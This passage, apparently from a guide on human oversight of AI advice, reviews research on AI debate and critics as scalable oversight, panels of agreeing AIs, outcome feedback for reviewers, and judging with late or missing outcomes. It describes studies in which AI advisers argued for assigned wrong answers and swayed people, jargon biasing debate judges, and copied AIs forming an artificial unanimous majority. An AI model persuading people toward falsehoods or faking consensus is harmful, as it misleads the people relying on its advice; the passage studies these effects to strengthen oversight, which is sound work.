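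The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. In three of five combinations of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher when they also heard the critic than when they heard only the first AI. They accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart rather than more sceptical in general. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

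Judges benefited from a critic only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. One judge that didn't benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did some checking of its own in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, this fell to 16 to 31 percent, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. This explanation is a hypothesis based on only five combinations, and it hasn't been tested on people.

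A good critic turns an argument that the judge can't assess into a specific claim that the judge can check. If the critic says "this program fails when the list is empty", the judge can run the program on an empty list, whereas "the reasoning is unsound" only adds another opinion.

Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable after the critic's opening statement. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second AI that also defended its own solution did not close the gap. An organisation that wants to try this could therefore start with one answer and one independent critique, which would also take less time to read than a full debate.

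*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two AIs that disagree look for the step that decides their dispute, and either can adopt the other's answer. Judges, again language models, were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. But the method assumes that both AIs reason honestly. If they agree on a wrong answer, there is no disagreement to warn the judge.

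### Asking several AIs

An organisation could ask several AIs for advice and see whether they agree, instead of having them argue. Agreement can be strong evidence, but only if the AIs make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs are each right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and all three are wrong 2.7 percent of the time, so a unanimous answer is right in 93 percent of cases. When they split two to one, the majority is right in only 70 percent of cases, no better than one AI. The same is true of a three-to-two split among five. If the three AIs make identical mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 70 percent of the time.

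Different models may share too many mistakes to be useful checks on one another. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the best single model, at 89.55 percent, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

In the first study in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted incomes, rearrests and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered first, then saw advice and a written explanation from one, three or five AIs, each right exactly 70 percent of the time. People were significantly more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one when predicting incomes (73.7 against 70.6 percent) and dating outcomes, but not rearrests. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better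 than advice from one on any task.

The table shows how often people who had three advisers, and who disagreed with the majority at first, switched to its answer.

| Task | Advice | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Rearrest | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Rearrest | Split 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
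| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

People switched about twice as often when the AIs were unanimous, whether the advice was right or wrong. Within each row, people were not much more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice, and with unanimous advice on rearrests and dating they were slightly less likely to. Their accuracy could still improve because unanimous advice was right more often. So people were responding to the number of AIs that agreed, and the explanations did little to help them tell right advice from wrong.

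Following the majority is partly sensible, because a majority of partly independent advisers is informative. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Others described pressure to conform, although average ratings of pressure were only between 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. A single dissenter among five AIs made people significantly less likely to switch their answers on two of the three tasks. A three-to-two split did not improve people's accuracy on any task, which fits the arithmetic above. Some people found the disagreement confusing. In a second study, giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not change accuracy.

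Because AIs are easy to copy, anyone can create a unanimous panel. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could use an artificial majority to steer people. Before showing staff that three AIs agree, an organisation should test them on cases with known answers and count how often all three are wrong together. If they usually fail together, the screen should present them as one adviser. Otherwise, it should show a dissenting AI's reason where people will read it before they change their answer.

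### When debate should fail

A critic can't help if it misses the same errors as the judge. It is likely to miss an error when it is a copy of the AI that wrote the answer and the error comes from something both learned in training. A debate with assigned sides keeps the critic from silently agreeing with the answer, but if both sides' answers are wrong, the judge can only choose a wrong one.

Debate probably also fails when the judge can't check the point that would settle the dispute. If one AI says that the shop's sales data need a seasonal correction of 4 percent and the other says 9 percent, a manager who can't work out the correction can only judge which AI sounds more convincing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that techniques such as jargon and extra length moved 369 human judges about 9 percentage points towards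 the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

An organisation can test for these problems with the same kind of randomised test as for quoted passages, using a few hundred answers it already knows to be right or wrong. Reviewers would see the answer alone, the answer with the AI's justification, or the answer with the justification and a critique. Some right answers should come with a fluent but mistaken critique, because reviewers who reject those answers are trusting the critique instead of checking it.

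## Showing people how their decisions turned out

An organisation can use cases with known answers to teach its reviewers as well as to test them. After a reviewer decides, the screen shows the correct answer beside the reviewer's answer and the AI's. This outcome feedback can teach reviewers how accurate the AI is, how accurate they are, and which kinds of case each handles better.

Someone who learns only that the AI is more accurate overall can follow it every time, but will do no better than the AI alone. To do better, they have to know which kinds of cases they judge more accurately than the AI. Learning this takes more cases than comparing overall accuracy, because they need a separate record of results for each kind.

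### Practice with and without feedback

Practice without feedback seems to teach people little about an AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's advice.) For each face, people estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw which answer an AI thought more likely, and could then revise their estimate. They never saw the correct age.

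Before the advice, 61.8 percent of people's estimates fell on the correct side of 50 percent. After it, 66.2 percent did, while the AI was right 76.3 percent of the time. Neither the initial nor the revised estimates fell on the correct side significantly more often as the 160 rounds went on. Afterwards, people estimated on average that the AI had been right 67 percent of the time. The researchers had told about half of the participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, but even this group estimated 68 percent and used the advice in much the same way as the others.

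People can learn quickly when they get immediate feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a one-second animation of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's reported confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and people found out after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

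| The AI's reported confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (usually right when above 50 percent) | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (usually right when below 50 percent) | 42% | 69% |

With standard confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They went from accepting 72 percent of right answers and 48 percent of wrong ones to accepting 90 percent and 18 percent, which raises d′, a measure of this ability, from about 0.6 to 2.2. When confidence was reversed, however, 44 percent of people were still right on no more than 60 percent of the last 20 trials.

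The task was unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97 percent of the time from its confidence alone, and few real systems give such a clear signal.

#### How one error changes an expectation

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. Suppose the AI reports confidence *c*, and the person believes it has a chance *v* of being right. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], and the model assumes that

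log odds of *v* = *b* + *w* × (log odds of *c*).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each trial, the person compares what happened (*g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong) with what they expected, and adjusts both numbers:

change in *b* = α(*g* − *v*)

change in *w* = α(*g* − *v*) × (log odds of *c*)

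The learning rate α sets how fast they adjust. On average, people started with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69. When the AI reports 80 percent confidence, such a person expects it to be right 83 percent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.18, one wrong answer at that confidence lowers the expectation to 75 percent, while one right answer raises it only to 84 percent. An error is more surprising than a success, so it should change people's minds more. (The full model lets people learn at different rates from right and wrong answers.)

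### What people learn about themselves

Whether people should accept advice depends on their own accuracy as well as the adviser's. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, a controlled experiment, found that among people of equal ability, those who judged their own ability accurately gained more from AI. People who knew that their ability was low gained the most. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and Wang, 2024) found that bringing people's self-confidence closer to their real accuracy improved the decisions they made with an AI.

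In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, people went wrong mainly by overrating their own information. Scoring only the AI's answers would not have corrected this, so feedback on people's own answers may be as useful as feedback on the AI's.

Knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong helps only if the person can do better on those cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people predicted others' incomes with an AI's help. Showing them the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but hardly improved their decisions. One possible reason is that people and the AI tended to be wrong about the same cases. Feedback would not solve that problem, because someone who correctly distrusts the AI still has no better answer.

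### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

The best evidence that people need feedback to judge a conversational AI comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The researchers first asked people 30 questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic. For example, people had to say whether a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother.

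People then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. People who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

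The table shows how often people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on whether the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
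| 3. One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3. One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative because the researchers randomly chose who received feedback. Students who received feedback followed an adviser with a perfect record much more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how often students followed it.

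But in this experiment, the adviser's last answer was always wrong, and it concerned the question that the person had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was always a mistake. When the adviser had been right on every earlier question, 67 percent of people with feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38 percent of people without it. People had learned from the feedback that the adviser was reliable, but not how to notice when it was wrong. An organisation that shows its staff an AI's excellent record should expect them to miss more of its remaining errors, unless they also learn what those errors look like.

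Feedback on an adviser's bad record didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, people followed the adviser 61 percent of the time on a last question they felt unsure about, even though it had just been wrong four times in a row. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. So people can know that an adviser is unreliable and still follow it when they have no firm view of their own.

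Even without feedback, people resisted some false arguments. In the third experiment's first four conversations, the model persuaded 81 percent of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted the falsehoods were no more sceptical in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that, without other confirmation, people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

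#### Hints and human advisers

A hint was a single message stating the adviser's answer without reasons. Conversations persuaded people more often than hints did (42 percent against 17 percent), but the adviser's record had a similar effect on how often people switched in both cases. This suggests that people were mainly learning whether the adviser's answer was likely to be right, and that conversation separately made the answer more persuasive.

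In the fourth experiment, some of the adults recruited online acted as advisers. A perfect record helped the language model much more than it helped human advisers, perhaps partly because people often explained right answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers said something false in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model.

Trust in the language model was high from the beginning. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of people who disagreed with the model in their first conversation came to agree with it, before they knew anything about its record. Trust had little room to grow, so feedback mattered mostly because it lowered trust after errors.

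These experiments have limits. The participants in the first three were students at one American university, and nobody earned more for being right. Each participant had only five short conversations, all in one session, about questions with two options. The advisers also argued for assigned answers, whereas an ordinary assistant gives the answer it was trained to give. Most importantly, a perfect record is very easy to tell from one of constant failure. Reviewers usually have to distinguish a good adviser from a mediocre one, which takes many more cases.

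### Whether feedback leads to better decisions

Following better advisers more often should improve decisions, but few studies have checked whether it does. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' original meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback, and the median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies gave feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time.

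The researchers estimated synergy separately for results with and without feedback.

| Results included | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

(The figures are values of Hedges' *g* with 95 percent credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95 percent probability under the researchers' model. The model estimates each difference separately, so it need not equal the gap between the two columns.)

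In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. That is plausible because a reviewer who sees both an explanation and the correct answer can learn which explanations tend to go with errors.

But the evidence for this is weak. Both estimates of synergy with feedback have intervals that include zero, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks at which people were better. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies, but this can't replace random assignment. The researchers called human learning "crucial" in the title of an earlier version of the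 paper, and the more cautious title of August 2026 suits the evidence better.

Feedback also can't make a poor explanation informative. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people 20 training cases in which they predicted an AI's decision from its explanation and then saw the decision. People did better than chance from the seventh case onwards when the explanations were fully correct, but never clearly beat chance in training when the explanations were 85 percent correct or worse.

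#### An experiment that varied feedback

In 2024, Ahn and colleagues published two experiments that randomly assigned whether people received feedback. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They gave a probability for each of 12 couples, including two for practice, then went through the same couples again with predictions from an AI that was about 79 percent accurate. Half of the experimental groups then saw what each couple had decided. Some groups also saw an explanation of the AI's predictions.

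To measure reliance, the researchers used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) ÷ (first prediction − AI's prediction)

If someone first says 40 percent, sees the AI's 60 percent and moves to 50 percent, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 1 means that they adopted the AI's figure. If they move past the AI's figure to 80 percent, the weight is 2, and if they move away from it to 30 percent, the weight is −0.5.

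| Effect of feedback, in standard deviations | Experiment 1 (800 people) | Experiment 2 (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about +0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | about +0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Size of error | about −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | about −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |

Feedback made people rely on the AI more in both experiments, but it clearly improved their predictions in only one, and only slightly. The benefit was limited partly because feedback made people react in more extreme ways. The share of predictions that overshot the AI's advice rose from 8.5 to 21.3 percent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2 to 6.6 percent. Moderate overshooting didn't hurt people's scores, but overshooting by a lot or moving away from the advice did.

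People who received feedback also reacted strongly to bad experiences. If following the AI had made one prediction worse, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate.

Feedback worked no better with explanations than without them, which counts against the pattern that Berger and colleagues found. However, the explanations were bar charts of the features that had influenced the AI, and such charts rarely help people check an answer. Ten or so couples is also very little experience to learn from, particularly when the outcome depends partly on luck.

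### How many cases it takes

To see how much anyone could learn from so few cases, suppose a reviewer wants to know whether an AI is right 80 percent or 60 percent of the time, and starts out thinking the two are equally likely. A right answer is 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 times as likely if the AI's accuracy is 80 percent rather than 60 percent, and a wrong answer is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 times as likely.

The reviewer multiplies the odds by 1.33 after every right answer and halves them after every wrong one. It is easier to add logarithms, which are +0.288 for a right answer and −0.693 for a wrong one. If the AI really is right 80 percent of the time, the average evidence per case is

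0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.09.

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so the reviewer needs roughly 33 cases to reach them. The studies that Berger and colleagues examined had a median of 30 trials, so even a perfect learner who got feedback on every trial would, on average, not have reached those odds by the end of a typical study. After 11 couples, a participant in the speed-dating experiments could have expected odds of only about 2.7 to 1.

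Luck matters too. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time has only about a 50 percent chance of having reached odds of 20 to 1 after 33 cases, and about a 79 percent chance after 60.

Harder questions take longer to answer. The last two rows of the table use the earlier example, in which the person is right on 70 percent of cases, the AI is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of those.

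| What the reviewer wants to know | Cases needed for odds of 20 to 1, on average |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI is right 80% or 60% of the time | 33 |
| Whether the AI is right 80% or 75% of the time | 430 |
| Which of them is usually right when they disagree | 56 |
| The same, for each of four equally common kinds of case | 220 |

In the debt court, an attorney would take about 15 hours to review 220 files at four minutes each, which is a reasonable amount of training for someone who will review thousands. A reviewer who forgets earlier results will need more files, but one who can see why the AI was wrong may need fewer. For example, a reviewer who has seen the AI misread two faint dates can start checking faint dates before there are enough cases to measure how often it misreads them.

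### When errors come in a run

By the same calculation, one wrong answer cancels about 2.4 right ones, so an error should lower trust noticeably but not wipe out a long record. A reviewer at odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better AI should still be at 10 to 1 after another error.

People don't always react in proportion to the mistakes they see. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

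A run of errors can have lasting effects. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a stated confidence level. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. People bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and then found out. For some participants, the AI gave between one and nine confident wrong answers after the tenth question and then went back to normal.

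A single such error did not significantly change how much people bet. Five errors lowered the average bet by about 1.4 cents. From the 19th question on, after the planted errors had ended, people who had seen none earned 207 cents, those who had seen five earned 158, and those who had seen nine earned 118.

Some of this caution was reasonable, since an AI that has just been confidently wrong five times may be so again. But the caution lasted even after people had relearned how to read the AI's confidence. In the final 20 questions, people who had seen five errors judged its answers correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for those who had seen none. Yet they bet an average of 5.3 cents, while those who had seen no errors bet 6.8 cents.

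These results suggest that not everyone abandons an AI after one mistake. The reaction probably depends on how surprising the error is, how many more errors follow, and whether people can get an answer another way. An organisation can reduce the risk of people abandoning an AI by telling them, before they start using it, roughly how many mistakes to expect.

### How to design the feedback

The system should save the reviewer's own answer before showing the AI's, because otherwise it can't score the reviewer separately. It should then show the correct answer as soon as the final decision is recorded, while the reviewer still remembers the case. None of these experiments compared feedback after each case with a weekly summary, but someone who sees only a weekly total can't connect an error with the document that caused it. In the debt court, the feedback should also include the page that settles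 the question.

A single result is weak evidence of whether to trust the person or the AI. The screen should therefore show it beside a running score for each, split by kind of case.

| Bank statements | Files | Reviewer right alone | Assistant right | Disagreements | Reviewer right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 150 | 132 (88%) | 142 (95%) | 24 | 7 |
| Scanned | 50 | 40 (80%) | 33 (66%) | 21 | 14 |
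| All | 200 | 172 (86%) | 175 (88%) | 45 | 21 |

The rows for typed and scanned statements show that the reviewer should usually use the assistant's answer on typed statements and their own on scanned ones. That rule would have given 182 right answers, seven more than the assistant alone. From the totals alone, the reviewer would conclude that it hardly matters whose answer they use. They would not discover the rule either if the screen showed only their final score with the assistant's help.

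Reviewers have to be able to recognise each kind of case before they know the answer, so "scanned statements" is a more useful category than "files the assistant misreads". There should also be only a few kinds, because with many, one is likely to look bad by chance. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time on each of 20 kinds of case, and a reviewer sees ten cases of each. There is a 77 percent chance that at least one kind will show three or more errors, and the reviewer may wrongly decide that the AI can't handle that kind.

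The practice files should include enough of the AI's errors for reviewers to learn what they look like. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, 33 ordinary files will contain fewer than two errors on average. The trainer can add more, but should tell reviewers and show them the AI's normal accuracy, or they may conclude that it is much worse than it is. Reviewers need new practice files and a new record for each new version of the AI, because it may make different errors.

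To find out whether the feedback works, an organisation can give it to a random half of its reviewers during training. All the reviewers would then judge new files with the AI but without feedback. If those trained with feedback follow more of the AI's wrong advice as well as more of its right advice, they have only learned to trust the AI more. It should be clear in advance whether reviewers earn more for a better score, because this may change the effect of feedback.

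### Signs that feedback is misleading people

If reviewers overreact to errors, they will reject more correct advice just after the AI has made a mistake. The evaluator can compare how often each reviewer follows correct advice in the ten cases before an error and the ten cases after it. A brief dip is reasonable, but if a reviewer is still rejecting more correct advice 50 cases later, and the AI has been as accurate as usual, the reviewer is giving the error too much weight. Showing the reviewer the full record may help.

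Too much trust is harder to notice, because scores keep rising while the AI is right. The trainer can test for it by including a wrong recommendation on a file with clear evidence, after a long run of right ones. If reviewers miss it more often than similar errors near the start, the AI's good record has made them less careful. The trainer should tell them afterwards what happened and show them the evidence they missed.

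Reviewers can also learn false rules. Occasionally asking them in which cases they distrust the AI will reveal some of these. If a reviewer says the assistant is unreliable on one bank's statements, the evaluator can check the assistant's record on those statements. Two errors in five files would be weak evidence, but 20 in 50 would be a good reason to warn everyone.

A group's average can improve even when many of its members have learned little. In Li and Steyvers' experiment with reversed confidence, the group improved greatly although nearly half of its members had hardly learned the pattern. An organisation should look at each reviewer's results separately. Someone who still follows right and wrong advice equally often after 200 files with feedback may need a simple rule for when to use the AI's answer, or may need to move to a different job.

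## What to do when outcomes come late, are noisy or are never seen

In training, an organisation can show reviewers the correct answer after every file, because someone has already worked it out. At work, the outcome of a decision may take years to arrive or never arrive, and people can learn the wrong lesson from the outcomes they do see.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgement it concerns, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later judge. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error.

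Suppose a personnel manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager never sees how the others would have performed. If the new staff get excellent mentors, they will do well and the test will look better than it is. If the local university lowers its admission standards, the manager's experience with its earlier graduates no longer applies. Seeing more cases of the same kind may not correct any of these errors.

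### When experience deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regularities that a person can learn, and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. A trader is unlikely to develop such skill at picking shares, because a share's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

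Better feedback would help the attorneys in the debt court. The dates in a file determine whether a claim is too late, but attorneys hardly ever learn that they got one wrong. Better feedback would not help the trader, who already sees new prices every second but can learn almost nothing from them.

The same conditions apply to learning to recognise when an AI is wrong. People can't tell from their confidence whether they have met these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. *Unable to Tell Kind from Wicked Environments* (2018) reports four experiments in which people were insensitive to whether outcome feedback was useful. So an organisation should look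 at what feedback its reviewers get, instead of asking them whether they have learned from experience.

Years of experience are a poor reason to override an AI where regularities are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage when regularities are weak because they can detect weak clues and use them consistently.

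### How outcomes mislead people

Delayed feedback can make it hard to tell which decision caused a result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed how 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. Each player had five aircraft and decided once a minute, for up to seven minutes, how many to send out. One AI advised on defending the player's ship and the other on attacking the enemy's. Players saw a final score when the game ended.

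The defence adviser recommended sending out several defenders as soon as the enemy arrived, but players tended to score best when they sent them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players tended to blame the wrong adviser.

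The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers inferred blame from how people played, and did not analyse the players' answers about which adviser they trusted. There was no comparison group with faster feedback, and the screen showed a running score throughout. Some games were also harder than others, so a bad score didn't always mean a bad decision. Still, it would be sensible for any organisation that uses several AIs to record what each one advised and whether people followed it, because otherwise nobody can work out later which one was at fault.

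Chance can mislead people even when outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose an AI correctly warns that some loan applicants each have a 30 percent chance of defaulting, which is too high for the bank to make money. An officer who ignores the warning three times has a 34 percent chance of seeing all three loans repaid. If that happens, the officer may conclude that the AI is too cautious.

Sometimes the decision itself changes the outcome. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. The predictions came true because the physician's hands spread the disease from one patient to the next. An AI's warning can have the opposite effect. If it correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent this, the warning looks like a false alarm. Staff who judge the AI by such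 outcomes will learn to ignore it.

### What a bail judge never finds out

In the United States, a judge often decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court can see whether they return for their hearing and whether the police arrest them again, but if the judge detains them, nobody learns what they would have done. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, calls this the selective label problem.

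A false rule can last indefinitely if the person using it never sees the outcomes that would disprove it. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some judges made better decisions than an algorithm recommended and others made worse ones. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though such an address does little to predict how people behave on release. A judge who always jails these defendants will never see one return to court as promised.

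Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a way to estimate some of the missing outcomes. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 6 fail to appear in court, while a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 and 14 fail to appear. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 defendants account for 8 of the failures, so about 40 percent of the defendants jailed only by the strict judge would have failed to appear if released. The method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tried several assumptions about them.

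They found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. In simulations, following an algorithm instead could have reduced crime (mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The law in this setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Such a comparison would be less fair for sentencing, because judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may not be one.

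Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a less encouraging result from the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but they wrongly expected reoffending, or failed to expect it, at the same rates as judges without the score. The trial used a simple score based on nine factors, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a more advanced algorithm.

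Laboratory studies can also make people look better at predicting reoffending than they would be in a courtroom. In one well-known experiment, members of the public did comparatively well, but they were told immediately after each prediction whether it was right. People were considerably less accurate in studies without immediate feedback. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and never learns what those kept in jail would have done if released.

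### Substitutes for missing outcomes

The debt court could mix files with known answers into attorneys' ordinary work and show them the answer after each decision. If one file in 50 is planted, an attorney who reviews 120 files a day will see about 12 planted files a week. Reviewing them takes 2 percent of the attorney's time, not counting the work of preparing the files. There is some evidence that people learn well from artificial experience. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who had watched simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

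Attorneys will take extra care over planted files if they can recognise them, so the files have to look ordinary. The court must also make sure that none of them leads to a real judgment. The main weakness is that planted files contain only mistakes that somebody thought of, so they won't reveal a new kind of error.

#### Auditing a random sample

An audit can find mistakes that nobody expected. An expert reads a random sample of finished files from start to finish, without seeing what the assistant recommended or the reviewer decided. If 12 of 200 decisions turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6 percent. A rough 95 percent interval for the true rate is

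*p* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*],

where *p* is the share of errors and *n* is the number of files. Here it runs from 2.7 to 9.3 percent. The formula is unreliable when there are only a few errors, so the table uses a more accurate one, the score interval.

| Files audited | Errors found | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
| 200 | 12 | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
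| 800 | 48 | 6% | 4.6% to 7.9% |

Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many files. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each, 200 files take about 67 hours. An audit of that size is enough to reveal a set-up that is much worse than expected, but it could easily miss a drop in the error rate from 6 to 4 percent. Even if 50 files contain no errors, the true error rate could be almost 6 percent.

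The court may want to audit more heavily the files on which the reviewer overrode the assistant. Suppose these are 10 percent of all files, and the expert audits 100 of them and 100 of the rest, finding 30 errors among the overrides and 2 among the others. The overall error rate is then 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 percent. The raw audit figure of 32 in 200, or 16 percent, is too high because overrides make up half of the audit but only a tenth of the files. Auditing only the overrides would have missed the errors that the reviewer and the assistant share, which account for 1.8 of the 4.8 percentage points.

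An audit works only if the file contains the answer. A detained defendant's file won't show whether they would have returned to court. A lender can approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, accepting some defaults to learn which applicants would repay. A court could hardly justify releasing dangerous defendants at random, so it has to rely on differences in leniency between judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

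#### Earlier outcomes and expert opinion

People can predict something that happens sooner. A bail judge could write down the chance that a defendant will miss the next hearing, instead of waiting to see whether they reoffend. A missed hearing is also easier to measure than reoffending, because many crimes go unreported and the number of arrests depends partly on police resources.

People can become too confident in judgements on which they get little feedback. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term predictions and very little on long-term ones, but feel equally sure of both. An organisation that scores early predictions should therefore occasionally use old cases to check whether the people who make them well also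 get the final outcome right.

If no outcome will ever settle the question, the majority view of several experts can be used as the correct answer, as the labellers' was in the trial of the court's assistant. Each case then takes at least three people's time. This method also measures agreement rather than truth, and experts who work without feedback may all have learned the same false rule, even if they are as well regarded as the typhoid physician was.

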